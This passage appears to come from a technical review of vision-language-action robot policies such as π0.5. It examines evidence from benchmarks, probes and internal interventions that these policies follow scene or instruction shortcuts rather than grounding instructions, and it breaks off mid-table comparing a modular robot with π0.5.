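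### Why success can hide an ignored instruction

Many robot datasets pair each scene with one task. If a table always appeared with the instruction "pick up the bottle", a policy could learn to pick up the bottle whenever it sees that table. It would then succeed in a test at the same table without using the instruction.

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA with the instructions hidden, so it had to choose its actions from what it saw. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated household activities, this vision-only model succeeded in 44.6% of trials. A model trained with language succeeded in 47.8%, so the instructions added only about three points.

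The team then repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark with four sets of tasks:

| LIBERO task set | Vision only | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In Spatial, Object and Long, each scene has one task. In Goal, several tasks share a scene, so a robot looking at the same bowls, stove and drawer may have to put a bowl in the drawer or on the stove. The vision-only model's 9.8% on Goal is about what it would get by picking one of the ten tasks at random.

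Lian and colleagues explain the difference with an inequality from information theory:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Here v is the camera view, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The left side is how much the instruction reveals about the action beyond what the scene reveals. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction given the scene. If ten tasks are equally likely in a scene, the right side is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If there is only one task, it is zero, and the policy can match the demonstrations without using the instruction.

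The same shortcut may exist in more varied data. On two large collections of real-robot demonstrations, the vision-only model predicted actions with a loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the model given instructions. In unfamiliar simulated scenes, however, the vision-only model succeeded in almost no trials.

These experiments show that a policy can succeed without instructions, but not whether a policy trained with instructions ignores them. To find that out, researchers have to change the instruction or scene given to such a policy.

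### Grasping at air

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that LIBERO tests policies on their training tasks, with barely visible shifts in the objects' positions. Their extended benchmark changes the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. The VLAs OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 succeed in over 90% of standard LIBERO trials, but they mostly failed when the positions or the task changed. When objects were moved in the Goal set, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of trials, while OpenVLA and π0 succeeded in none.

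Zhou and colleagues also describe individual trials, because a lower success rate does not show what the arm did when it failed. Most of these trials use the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket".

| Change | What the arm did |
|---|---|
| Alphabet soup replaces the salad dressing | Grasped the soup |
| The salad dressing is gone | Reached for its usual position and grasped at air |
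| The target object is in a new position | Moved toward the old position |
| The instruction is "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx" | Made nearly the same movements and grasped the salad dressing |

The soup trial is ambiguous on its own, because the policy may have mistaken the soup for salad dressing. The trial with the missing bottle is more informative, because there was no object to misidentify where the arm reached, and no other object it could have been reaching for. The policy seems to have learned to reach for the position the bottle occupied in the demonstrations. It could conceivably have hallucinated a bottle there, but that would not explain why the arm also goes to the old position when the real target is visible elsewhere.

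Zhou and colleagues explain the soup and missing-bottle trials by saying that the policy replays a familiar trajectory whatever the camera shows. Such a policy is not looking for any particular object, so it has made neither a goal error nor a perception error, although their label for these trials, "visual perceptual hallucinations", suggests a perception error.

The habit is probably stronger in some models than in others. Success for OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once an object had moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator, but π0.5 kept some success up to about 0.4. Zhou and colleagues give no counts for the trials in the table, so we know these errors happen but not how often.

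### Asking for another object in the same scene

A meaningless instruction gives the robot no alternative to its usual task. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) provided an alternative by naming a different object while keeping the scene fixed. For example, they changed "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" to "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". Both objects were visible and within reach, and in the simulated tests the training data covered every object the robot might have to pick up.

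The team tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. The simulated trials used the ten scenes of LIBERO's Object set, and the real-robot trials used six arrangements of objects. Observers recorded which object the arm clearly tried to reach and, separately, whether the robot finished the task.

| Setting and policy | Approached the requested object | Completed the requested task | Approached the original target | Completed the original task |
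|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation, GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation, FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation, LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

Poor control cannot explain these errors, because the robots usually picked up the original target and put it in the basket. Learning to predict future images did not help the two world-action models, which followed the new instruction even less often than π0.5.

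An ordinary perception error is also unlikely. In each simulated scene, Jiang and colleagues asked the policy for five other objects in turn. Misidentification would explain the ketchup scene only if the policy mistook the same ketchup bottle for milk, cream cheese, alphabet soup, salad dressing and barbecue sauce. It is more plausible that the scene determined where the arm went.

That could still happen in two ways. The policy may recognize the ketchup and reach for it because it always fetched ketchup in this scene, which would be a goal error. Or it may reach for the place where the ketchup was during training, as the policy in LIBERO-PRO did when the bottle was missing. The ketchup never moved in these trials, so either explanation fits the results.

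An investigator could test whether the arm is pursuing the ketchup or reaching for its original location by moving the ketchup, putting butter in its old spot, and asking for milk. The arm would go to the ketchup in the first case and to the butter in the second. Swapping the ketchup and the milk would be a poor test, because an arm that reached for the old spot would pick up the milk and appear to have followed the instruction.

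Some evidence suggests that end-to-end policies reach for familiar places rather than the named object. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that π0.5 succeeds in only 17% of trials when LIBERO-PRO swaps objects' positions in the Object set and leaves the instruction unchanged. Some of those failures may be poor grasps at unfamiliar positions, however, so the figure does not show how often the arm went to the wrong place.

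### Words that affect the arm without directing it

The policies did respond to language. Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, built from templates such as "Find the {adjective} {noun} and bring it to the {noun}", and counted how often each policy still completed the original task. π0.5's success rate fell from 98.2% to 64.9% in the Object set and from 98.0% to 11.7% in the Goal set, where the scene alone does not determine the task. These results qualify LIBERO-PRO's trial with a meaningless instruction. A policy given such an instruction may often behave as usual in a one-task scene, but it can't do so reliably when several tasks share the scene.

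Replacing only the object names with random nouns lowered the success rate less. π0.5 still completed 96.6% of the Object tasks and 81.5% of the Goal tasks. Apparently, the rest of the sentence, or just its familiar form, was often sufficient for the policy to perform its usual task.

Jiang and colleagues also examined the movements predicted at each network's intermediate layers. They took one successful run per policy, kept the images fixed and changed the instruction. Naming another visible object changed the predicted movements, though generally less than a random sentence did. They measured the size of the change but not its direction, so the result does not show whether the arm's planned path bent toward the new object.

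### Why a policy may not use what it encodes

One possible explanation is that the network loses the name of the requested object along the way. Jiang and colleagues tested this with linear probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from a network's internal vectors. They averaged the vectors at the positions of the instruction's words and trained probes to identify the requested object from the result. They used 60 combinations of scene and request in simulation and 36 on the real robot, holding some out for testing.

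The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly before and after the team fine-tuned the policies on the robot tasks. When the requested object was milk, the probes could still identify it from the vectors, although the policies usually went for something else.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Let s stand for the object that the scene usually calls for and t for the object that the instruction names. Each is +1 for ketchup and −1 for milk. The arm's direction is

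a = wₛ·s + wₜ·t,

where a positive value means moving toward the ketchup. In training, s and t always agree, so any two weights that add up to 1 reproduce the demonstrations perfectly. Suppose that training settles on wₛ = 0.9 and wₜ = 0.1. If the user then asks for milk in the ketchup scene, a = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the arm still goes to the ketchup. A probe could read t without error, because the network stores it exactly. The new request even changes the output, from 1.0 to 0.8, but not by enough to change the target.

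The position of the probes also limits what they can show. The instructions differed only in the name of the target, and the probes read the vectors at the instruction's words. High accuracy there shows that the word "milk" was still encoded, which rules out only the loss of the word at those positions. As Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the policy had connected the word to the carton on the table. A policy that retains "milk" would pass the test whether it cannot find the milk or has found it and goes for the ketchup anyway.

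In one example, Jiang and colleagues changed the request from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but π0.5's attention from the words naming the target stayed on the tomato sauce, which the policy then grasped. If this attention guided the arm, the policy had matched the right phrase to the wrong object, which would be a perception error. But this is a single example, and they do not claim that the attention caused the grasp. To find out which information the policy acts on, researchers have to change that information inside the network, by cutting pathways or replacing internal states. Studies that do this have reached different conclusions about what π0.5 follows.

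### Errors that are worse than chance

If a robot has only two objects to choose from and can't tell them apart, it should choose correctly about half the time. If it does much worse, something is biasing it toward the wrong one.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes such a case in a coffee-making task. In training, the word "red" went with a downward movement. The researchers then moved the red object to the top and asked the policies for "red" or "blue". In a separate layout, they asked for "top" or "bottom". The policies had seen every object and location in training.

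| Policy | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

GR00T N1.6 grasped the right object every time when the instruction gave the object's position, so it could follow words and control the arm. When the instruction gave the object's colour instead, it was right only 5% of the time. The researchers conclude that "red" triggered the learned downward movement without the policy checking which object was red. The policy didn't need to identify either colour to make this error, so the error doesn't show that the robot was colour-blind or was aiming for the blue object.

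Being-H0.5 tended to grasp the upper object regardless of the instruction, which explains its high scores for "top" and for "red". π0.5 often stopped early, which makes its scores harder to interpret, because a robot that stops early has not chosen the wrong object. The three policies failed the same test for apparently different reasons, so a diagnosis of one VLA may not apply to another.

### Sorting failures from behaviour

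Each of the preceding tests checks for one suspected cause of error. Researchers who run a broader set of tasks often sort the failures afterwards by watching what the robot did.

Xu and colleagues tested π0.5 on a real robot with two tasks, storing items in a box and putting an object on a plate. π0.5 handled both well when the user gave one instruction at a time, but it failed all 20 trials when a single prompt contained both tasks. The team attributed 12 failures to task identification, where the robot carried out the wrong subtask or switched at the wrong moment. They attributed the other 8 to grounding within a task, where it acted on the wrong object or otherwise mishandled the instructed target. In one trial, π0.5 put the objects for both tasks into the box and stopped.

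The comparison with separate instructions is more useful than the labels for finding the source of the errors. Poor recognition probably doesn't explain most of the failures, because every object had appeared in training and the robot could find those objects when a shorter prompt named them. The 12 task-identification failures look like goal errors caused by the longer prompt. The 8 grounding failures are less clear, because a robot that puts the wrong object on the plate may have confused which name belonged to which task or may have misidentified an object.

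Xu and colleagues' policy, APT, first learns movements from images alone and then learns to use language. It completed 13 of the same 20 trials, with 2 task-identification failures, 4 grounding failures and 1 physical failure. The improvement shows that training can reduce these errors, but not which internal fault caused them in π0.5.

In a simulated pick-and-place test, the team also scored whether a robot went for the right object separately from whether it completed the task. With familiar objects, π0.5 went for the right object in 98% of trials and completed the task in 84%, so most failures came after it had chosen correctly. With unfamiliar objects and surroundings, it went for the right object in 62% and completed the task in 50%, so about three quarters of its failures began with the wrong choice. But an unfamiliar object has both a new name and a new appearance, and the scores don't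 show which one caused the wrong choices.

An error that looks visual can have another explanation. Xu and colleagues observed that π0.5 confused a grape with an eggplant when their colours were similar. The robot may have failed to tell the two purple objects apart. But it had been trained to pick up the eggplant and not the grape, so it may instead have favoured the familiar object.

### Wrong object or wrong instance

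Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias (2026), in *Spa-Bench*, use finer categories of failure. They tested VLAs on a real tabletop arm with instructions that describe the target by its state, size or position, such as "Place the third object from the left in the bowl". The tests paired familiar objects with familiar descriptions in combinations absent from the training instructions. Evaluators noted what went wrong in each failed trial and later assigned the failure to one of nine categories. These distinguish choosing the wrong kind of object from choosing the wrong instance of the right kind, such as an upright cup instead of the upside-down one.

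The team also repeated some scenes with instructions that named the target. π0.5 succeeded in 45.0% of these matched scenes when it had to work out the target from a description, and in 83.3% when the instruction named it. The other two policies that completed the full set of tests, MolmoAct2 and a version of GR00T N1.7, improved by 28 and 40 percentage points. Because the scene and the required movement stayed the same, most of the difference must come from how the policies used the description.

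When instructions identified an object by its place in a row, the three policies failed 79 times, and 74 of those failures involved the wrong object. When instructions named the object directly, success rates on the same task were 85% to 100%. The policies could evidently recognize and lift the objects, but they often failed to find the one that was "third from the left". The wrong-object category does not show whether they misunderstood the phrase or miscounted the objects.

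When instructions specified an object's state, 75 of 77 failures involved the wrong instance. The policies found cups when asked for a cup, so they were not confusing categories. It is still unclear whether the robot ignored the word "upside-down" or failed to see which cup was upside down.

π0.5 chose correctly in 36% of these trials and GR00T N1.7 in 34%. If each scene contained two white cups, as in the published example, both policies did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. An inability to see the difference between the cups would not by itself produce that result. The training instructions had paired "upright" with the white cup but never "upside-down", so the policies may have learned to expect the upright one. This would suggest a goal error, unless the cups happened to be arranged so that the wrong one was easier to reach.

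Tien-Smith and colleagues also gave instructions that no object in the scene satisfied. Across three tasks and three policies, the robot correctly stayed still in only 3 of 180 trials. This resembles the LIBERO-PRO result, where the arm still moved when the bottle was missing.

### Explaining failures from sparse features

Behavioural categories depend on an observer's interpretation. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, a method for explaining failures using the network's activity instead.

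MIND uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each internal vector x as a sum of a few features chosen from a large set:

x ≈ b + Σ αᵢuᵢ

Each uᵢ is a fixed direction, αᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. At any moment, most αᵢ are zero. MIND names a feature after a fact about the robot or scene, such as "the gripper is near the bowl", if the fact is true at least 90% of the time when the feature fires. The name must then pass the same test on new trials. During a run, an alarm compares the named features' activity with their activity in successful runs, and a language model turns the largest differences into a short diagnosis.

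Ahmed and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes before it reaches a bowl. An observer can't tell whether the policy located the bowl incorrectly or decided to close too early. If the feature for closing next is active while the feature for being near the bowl is not, MIND reports an early decision to close. This distinction resembles the one between a goal error and a perception error because it separates the policy's intended next action from its representation of the scene.

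An inactive feature is weak evidence, however. To be given a name, a feature needs to fire on only 5% of the occasions when the fact is true. A feature near that minimum would be inactive most of the time even when the gripper was beside the bowl, and MIND could wrongly infer that the policy had not detected this.

The method is better at detecting failures than at explaining them. On simulated tasks with π0.5, its alarm scored 0.991 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of failures from successes. But the method identified the correct type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases with OpenVLA and about a third of those with π0.5. On a real robot that had to put a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot, it was right in 3 of the 8 failures that the team could score. There, it mainly failed to distinguish a lid that the robot never grasped from one that the robot grasped but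 did not place.

MIND would also be of limited use in explaining why a robot brought the red bowl. Its decision features describe the direction of the next movement and whether the gripper will open or close. They could show that the policy was about to close its gripper on the bowl, but not whether it had correctly identified the bowl and chosen it anyway or mistaken it for the mug.

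## Intervening inside end-to-end policies

Researchers can change what happens inside an end-to-end policy as it runs, even though it has no boxes for engineers to correct. They can block information from passing from one part of the network to another, or swap the policy's internal vectors for those from a different task. If the arm then goes to the right object, the change has helped to locate the error.

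Two studies from 2026 made such changes in π0.5. Both began with behavioural tests, because the researchers needed to know where the arm goes when it makes an error.

### Two shortcuts in six policies

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six VLAs on tasks from LIBERO's Object set, in which an arm puts a named grocery item in a basket. In each task's demonstrations, the requested item always stands in the same position, its training place. The team recorded where the gripper first closed rather than whether the robot finished the task.

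In the first test, the researchers swapped the positions of the requested item and another item but left the instruction unchanged. Five of the six policies almost always closed the gripper where the requested item had been during training, on whatever object was now there. Either the familiar scene or the familiar instruction could have caused this, so a second test separated the two.

In the second test, the team left the scene unchanged and asked for a different item in it. Suppose a scene normally goes with a request for soup, and the user asks for orange juice instead. The juice is near the edge of the table, but in the demonstrations for juice requests it stood where the milk is now. If the arm uses both the words and the image, it will go to the juice. If the scene alone determines the movement, it will go to the soup. If the words "orange juice" trigger a memorized reach, it will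 go to the milk.

| Policy | Item moved: closed at its training place | Item moved: closed on the item | New request: closed at the place of the scene's usual target | New request: closed at the requested item's training place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 100% | 0% | 83.5% | 15% |
| π0-FAST | 99.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 95.5% |
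| π0 | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 98.5% |
| π0.5 | 60.5% | 21% | 18% | 78.5% |

Zhang and colleagues call the first three policies' habit a scene shortcut and the π models' habit an instruction shortcut. Both shortcuts succeed in ordinary tests, where the requested item is the scene's usual target and is where it was in training. Only π0.5 ever reached an item that had moved, and even it closed on the requested item in only 2 of 200 runs in the second test.

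### Attention that follows the moved object

π0.5 might miss moved objects because it can no longer find them in the image. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the words for an object drew on each patch of the camera image. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of π0.5's attention from the words "wine bottle" to the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%.

Across nine moved objects, this attention averaged 6.4 times the level for the whole image. It fell to 1.3 times when the instruction named something else, so it depended on the name and not just on the object's appearance. In the four other policies the team measured, the average was between 0.8 and 1.5 times.

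π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 were all built on PaliGemma, a vision-language model whose attention follows objects when they are moved. π0.5 kept this ability through its general robot training, but π0 and π0-FAST had lost it before they were trained on LIBERO.

π0.5 therefore seems to locate the moved object even when the arm goes to the old place. But attention might reflect a location that the network computes and never uses. The team tested this by cutting connections.

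### Cutting two routes from words to motion

An instruction can affect π0.5's movements by two routes. On the direct route, the action expert reads the vectors for the instruction's words. On the image route, the vectors for the image patches first take in information from the words, which can mark the patch showing the soup as the relevant one. The action expert then reads these patch vectors.

Zhang and colleagues blocked each route by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer, while the robot still received the same images and instruction. They also checked that the blocking worked. Reordering the instruction's words did not change the image vectors when the image route was blocked, and replacing the word vectors did not change the predicted movements when the direct route was blocked.

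They then ran π0.5 in scenes where the requested item had traded places with another, 200 times for each condition:

| Route blocked | Closed on the moved item | Closed at its training place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image route | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct route | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

In two of the five tasks, the swap put the requested item where other items had stood in training, so a memorized reach could have landed on it by luck. The team left those reaches out of the first column but kept the completed tasks in the last one, which is how the last column can show 81 when the first shows 64.

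Blocking the image route removed every reach to the moved item, so π0.5 had been using the location found through that route. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the reaches, so that route had been directing the arm away from the item. Blocking both routes eliminated the increase, so the additional reaches also depended on the image route. In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the item in 199 of 200 runs without the direct route, because both routes lead to the same place there.

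The same cuts did almost nothing to help π0. With the direct route blocked, its arm still went to the training place in 198 of 200 runs. We would expect this if π0 had no usable location for the moved item, as its attention suggests. π0 and π0.5 had usually made the same mistake in the behavioural test, so the cuts revealed a difference that their movements had not.

The team then tested what the direct route carries. They moved the orange juice and had the action expert read the instruction for a second item, while the image patches still read the juice instruction. The gripper closed where the second item had been in training in 16 of 50 runs, but never when the action expert read the juice instruction or no instruction. The direct route therefore carries something that links an instruction to a place.

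### How a cut differs from a module boundary

Cutting a route is less precise than replacing a module's output. An engineer can read and correct a box or phrase because its meaning is agreed, but the vectors on π0.5's two routes have no agreed meaning and their contents are mixed. Zhang and colleagues point out that the word vectors already contain information from the image, and that the image route may also draw the arm to a location from training.

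Blocking only the item's name on the image route removed all the reaches to moved items, but blocking only the name on the direct route left them at 30, about where they had started. The vectors for the rest of the sentence must therefore carry enough information to produce the pull toward the training place, even though phrases such as "pick up the" are the same in every task.

Cutting a route also removes its information instead of correcting it. Without the direct route, π0.5 still closed its gripper at the training place in 61 runs. We can't tell from this how many of those runs would have succeeded if the direct route had carried the item's current location.

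### Strengthening one route and weakening the other

Zhang and colleagues turned the two cuts into a repair that needs no retraining. At each of the ten steps from noise to action, π0.5 predicts a velocity v, the direction in which to adjust the movement. The method also computes the velocity with each route blocked and takes the differences:

v_g = v − v(image patches cannot read the object names)

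v_d = v − v(action expert cannot read the instruction)

The first difference estimates the effect of the image route, and the second that of the direct route. The robot then uses

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d,

with a = 5 and b = 1. This strengthens the image route and subtracts the direct one.

In this invented example, a positive velocity leads to the moved soup and a negative one to the soup's training place. The velocity is v = −1.0, so the arm is heading the wrong way. Without the image route it would be −1.4, so v_g = 0.4. Without the direct route it would be 0.2, so v_d = −1.2. The corrected velocity is −1.0 + 5 × 0.4 + 1.2 = 2.2, which leads to the soup.

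Strengthening the whole instruction would make matters worse here. With no instruction, the velocity would be −0.2, so the instruction's total effect is −0.8, and doubling that effect gives −1.8. Similarly, when the team tried an existing method that amplifies the whole instruction, π0.5's reaches to the moved soup fell from 21 to 5 in 50 runs.

With the two routes adjusted separately, π0.5 reached moved items in 52.6% of 500 runs, up from 22.0%, and completed the task in 40.8%, up from 16.6%. Its success on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. The team had chosen a and b partly on the same tasks, but on runs that shared neither a task nor a starting state with that selection, reaches still rose from 18.2% to 42.5%.

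The results varied greatly by object. Reaches to the moved milk rose from 0 to 46 out of 50 runs, while reaches to the moved BBQ sauce stayed at 0. The policy had attended to the BBQ sauce bottle only slightly more when given its name than when given other names, so there was no good location signal to strengthen. One policy can therefore make the same mistake either because the direct route overrides the object's location or because it fails to find the object.

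The team also tested each adjustment separately in 200 runs. π0.5 reached the item 42 times with no adjustment, 89 times with the image route strengthened, 75 times with the direct route removed, and 105 times with both. The calculation used earlier for FILM's repairs gives 105 − 89 − 75 + 42 = −17. If neither adjustment spoiled a reach that would otherwise have succeeded, either one alone would have corrected the error in at least 17 of these runs, so neither route is the only source of the error in those runs.

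### Familiar behaviour in 381 trials

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) also studied the released LIBERO version of π0.5. They changed the instruction or the scene in 381 trials, and a reviewer compared each run with the demonstrations. In 69% of trials, the robot repeated behavior from the demonstrations. It carried out the original task 200 times, another demonstrated task 59 times, and a mixture 5 times. It followed the change, at least approximately, in 27% of trials, and moved without any coherent pattern in 4%.

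A second reviewer independently labelled 117 of the trials, and the two reviewers agreed well on whether the behaviour was familiar (a kappa of 0.78). The 69% includes some trials with mild changes, such as moving the target by 10 cm, where the familiar behaviour could still be correct. Without these trials, the share rises to 87% of 291 trials.

Changing the instruction often changed what the robot did, but not in the way requested. In LIBERO's Goal set, where ten tasks share one scene, the team changed several parts of an instruction at once, and the robot carried out a different demonstrated task in 21 of 30 trials. When they changed only the destination in the Spatial set, the robot kept to the original placement in all 30 trials.

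In nine trials, Chen and colleagues put another object in the target's usual place, shifted it by 10 cm, and left the instruction unchanged. Each time, the arm adjusted to the shift and picked up the wrong object. This shows that the robot was using the camera to guide its grasp rather than simply replaying a recorded path, although the camera image had not determined which object it picked up.

### Replacing the internal state

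Chen and colleagues then replaced all the vectors that π0.5's action expert reads from the language model. For example, the robot might face the soup task while the action expert received vectors from the start of the milk task. They tested all 50 valid pairs of tasks in the Object set, running each pair four times.

The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of the 200 altered runs and in none of the 200 controls, in which the action expert kept the original task's vectors. All of the controls completed the original task, and none of the altered runs did. The replacement worked in all four runs for 25 pairs and in none for 21.

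These vectors influence where the arm goes, but the experiment does not show which information in them matters. They contained the other task's opening image as well as its instruction, so the arm may have gone to the milk because of the word "milk" or because of where the milk stood in that image. The vectors also stayed fixed as the arm moved, which may be why no run completed the other task.

Two narrower tests suggest that the predicted movement depends on the instruction. The first kept the image the same and replaced only the instruction for a single prediction. The predicted movement shifted more toward demonstrations of the new task than toward those of other tasks, with an average cosine similarity of 0.44 against 0.18. The second test used frames recorded on a real UR5e arm. Swapping the instruction redirected the predicted movement in about three quarters of 48 pairs, while swapping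 the image did so in about a fifth. The arm did not carry out the altered prediction in either test.

### Why the demonstrations allow both kinds of policy

Chen and colleagues trace the problem to the demonstrations. They contrast two idealized policies. A grounded policy finds the object in the current scene that the words refer to and moves to it. An instruction-keyed policy looks up the most similar instruction from its training and repeats the movement paired with it. If the soup was in the same place in every soup demonstration, both policies produce the same movements on the training data.

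The training method gives no reason to prefer the first. Let a be the demonstrated action, ε the noise, xₜ their mixture at time t, s the scene and ℓ the instruction. The velocity that minimizes the training error is the average direction from noise to action:

v* = E[a − ε | xₜ, t, s, ℓ]

If the instruction alone nearly determines the action, replacing s and ℓ with k(ℓ), the closest instruction in the training set, barely changes this average:

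E[a − ε | xₜ, t, s, ℓ] ≈ E[a − ε | xₜ, t, k(ℓ)]

A network can therefore reach a low training error without learning how the movement should depend on the scene. More demonstrations of the same kind do not help. When the team increased the training data from 25% to 100% of the original demonstrations, success with swapped objects or changed tasks stayed at least 34 points below success on the original tasks.

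To repair this, they collected demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements. They trained three policies for a real UR5e arm, each on 400 demonstrations of putting an object in a box. The first policy's demonstrations all used one layout, and it succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with the objects in new positions. The second policy's demonstrations covered four layouts, and it succeeded in 30 of 40. The third used the same four layouts, but each training update also processed matching demonstrations from different layouts together, and it succeeded in 35 of 40. On the original layout, the first policy succeeded in all 40 trials and the other two in 37 each.

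The camera images must also show which movement is right. In an early simulated version, the team mirrored scenes front to back, which changed the required movement but left the most prominent objects in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

The success of this repair shows that the problem lay in the training data, not in a particular part of the network. But the repair fixed only what the new data covered. In simulation, when the instruction named a new destination, the repaired policy took objects to the old one in 3 of 30 trials, down from 29. It still picked up the black bowl when the instruction named another object, because every instruction in that task set had mentioned that bowl.

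### The disagreement over what π0.5 follows

When Jiang and colleagues asked π0.5 for a different object in the same scene, it still went for the original target in 86.5% of simulated runs, which looks like a scene shortcut. In a similar test by Zhang and colleagues, π0.5 went to the original target's location in only 18% of runs, and usually went to where the newly requested object had been during training.

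A software error could produce the first result. Chen and colleagues report that LIBERO-PRO's released evaluation code takes the instruction from a file's name, so when the benchmark changes a task, the policy receives the old instruction while the simulator scores the new one. A robot still told to "pick up the ketchup" would fetch the ketchup. Chen and colleagues corrected the error and used a scripted robot to confirm that the new tasks were feasible. It completed 90 of 100 runs on the changed Object tasks, compared with 11% for π0.5.

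The error casts doubt on any scores for changed tasks that came from the uncorrected code, but not on scores for moved objects, whose instructions stay the same. The error probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues changed the prompts in the original LIBERO scenes, and random sentences lowered π0.5's success, so new text reached the policy in at least those runs. They also found the same preference on a real robot. The new instructions must also have reached the policy in Zhang and colleagues' test, because they changed where the arm went.

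The layout of the tasks may explain more. LIBERO's Object set has only two training places, and the distances Zhang and colleagues report imply that five of the ten items share each place. The tomato sauce and the BBQ sauce share one, so if someone asks for the BBQ sauce in the tomato sauce scene, an arm that goes to the tomato sauce could be following either the scene or the words. Zhang and colleagues chose five combinations of scene and request in which the two places differed, while Jiang and colleagues asked for all five alternatives in each of ten scenes.

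At most four of the five alternatives in a scene can share the original target's training place, so this overlap can account for at most 80% of the requests. In the other runs, an arm following the words should often have gone to a third object, but by Jiang and colleagues' figures, that happened in at most 0.5% of runs. The two results would agree only if the overlap were close to its maximum and nearly all the remaining items already stood at their own training places.

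The same overlap affects Jiang and colleagues' example of misplaced attention, in which π0.5 was asked for BBQ sauce but its attention stayed on the tomato sauce. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5's attention followed most other objects by name but not BBQ sauce, so the example may be weak evidence about those other objects.

The two groups may also have tested differently trained versions of π0.5. Zhang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used the same released checkpoint and got similar scores, 16.6% and 18.2%, when items in the Object set were swapped. Jiang and colleagues' π0.5 did about as well as the released version on the ordinary Object tasks, but scores on those tasks don't show which shortcut a policy uses. Because the demonstrations fit several solutions, another training run could have produced a policy that relies more on the scene.

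Testing the released checkpoint on all 50 of Jiang and colleagues' combinations would show how much of the disagreement remains. The testers would need to record which place the arm went to (the requested item, its training place or the original target) and set aside the combinations in which two of these coincide.

### A wrong goal or an outdated belief

Suppose a user asks π0.5 for the soup, but the arm goes to where the soup was during training and picks up the butter that is there now. If blocking the direct route inside the policy makes the arm go to the soup instead, that route was a source of the error. We would then know where the error arose, but not whether it was a goal error or a perception error.

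The error could be one of perception or of goals. The arm went to a place associated with soup, so the policy seems to have had the right target but an outdated location for it. However, the words "alphabet soup" also drew attention to the can's new position, and the image route carried that location to the action expert. If this counts as representing the scene correctly, the error would be one of goals, because the direct route made the policy pursue something other than the soup.

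A simple outdated belief would also not explain why the gripper closed on the butter. π0.5 has a wrist camera, which should have given a robot expecting soup a good view of the mistake. The nine trials in which the arm adjusted to a shifted wrong object are hard to explain for the same reason. The policy may never check an object's identity once the hand is close, or the words may trigger a learned reach that involves neither a belief about the soup nor a goal of getting the butter.

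*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a way to distinguish a network's estimates from its commands. The researchers edited vectors in MolmoBot, another VLA, to represent a different wrist angle. The policy turned the wrist the opposite way, as if correcting for a rotation that had not happened. While they maintained the edit, the wrist turned by 1.0 to 1.3 times the false angle. They conclude that the edited vectors represented the policy's estimate of its wrist angle. By contrast, edits derived from the gripper's output directly changed whether the gripper opened or closed.

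The test works for the wrist because a false belief about the robot's own position, unlike one about the target's position, leads to a movement in the opposite direction. If researchers changed the robot's belief about the soup's position from left to right, the arm should move right, just as it should if they changed its command from reaching left to reaching right.

Using the soup as a landmark might be more informative. Researchers could move the soup, then ask the robot to put the milk next to it. If the network stores an outdated location for the soup, the milk should end up beside the soup's old place. A learned motion for picking up soup should not send the arm there. However, the policy would first need demonstrations of placing things beside the soup, and these could change what it associates with the word "soup".

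## Modular and end-to-end systems on the same tasks

Interventions inside π0.5 can help explain why it reaches for the wrong place, but to learn whether a modular robot would do better, researchers have to give both designs the same objects and the same instruction. The most detailed comparisons are between the modular robot TiPToP and π0.5-DROID, a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on 350 hours of demonstrations from a standard robot setup called DROID.

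### TiPToP and π0.5 in 28 scenes

Shen and colleagues gave TiPToP and π0.5 the same instructions and starting layouts in 28 tabletop scenes. TiPToP succeeded in 98 of 165 trials and π0.5 in 55.

| Type of scene | Example | TiPToP | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
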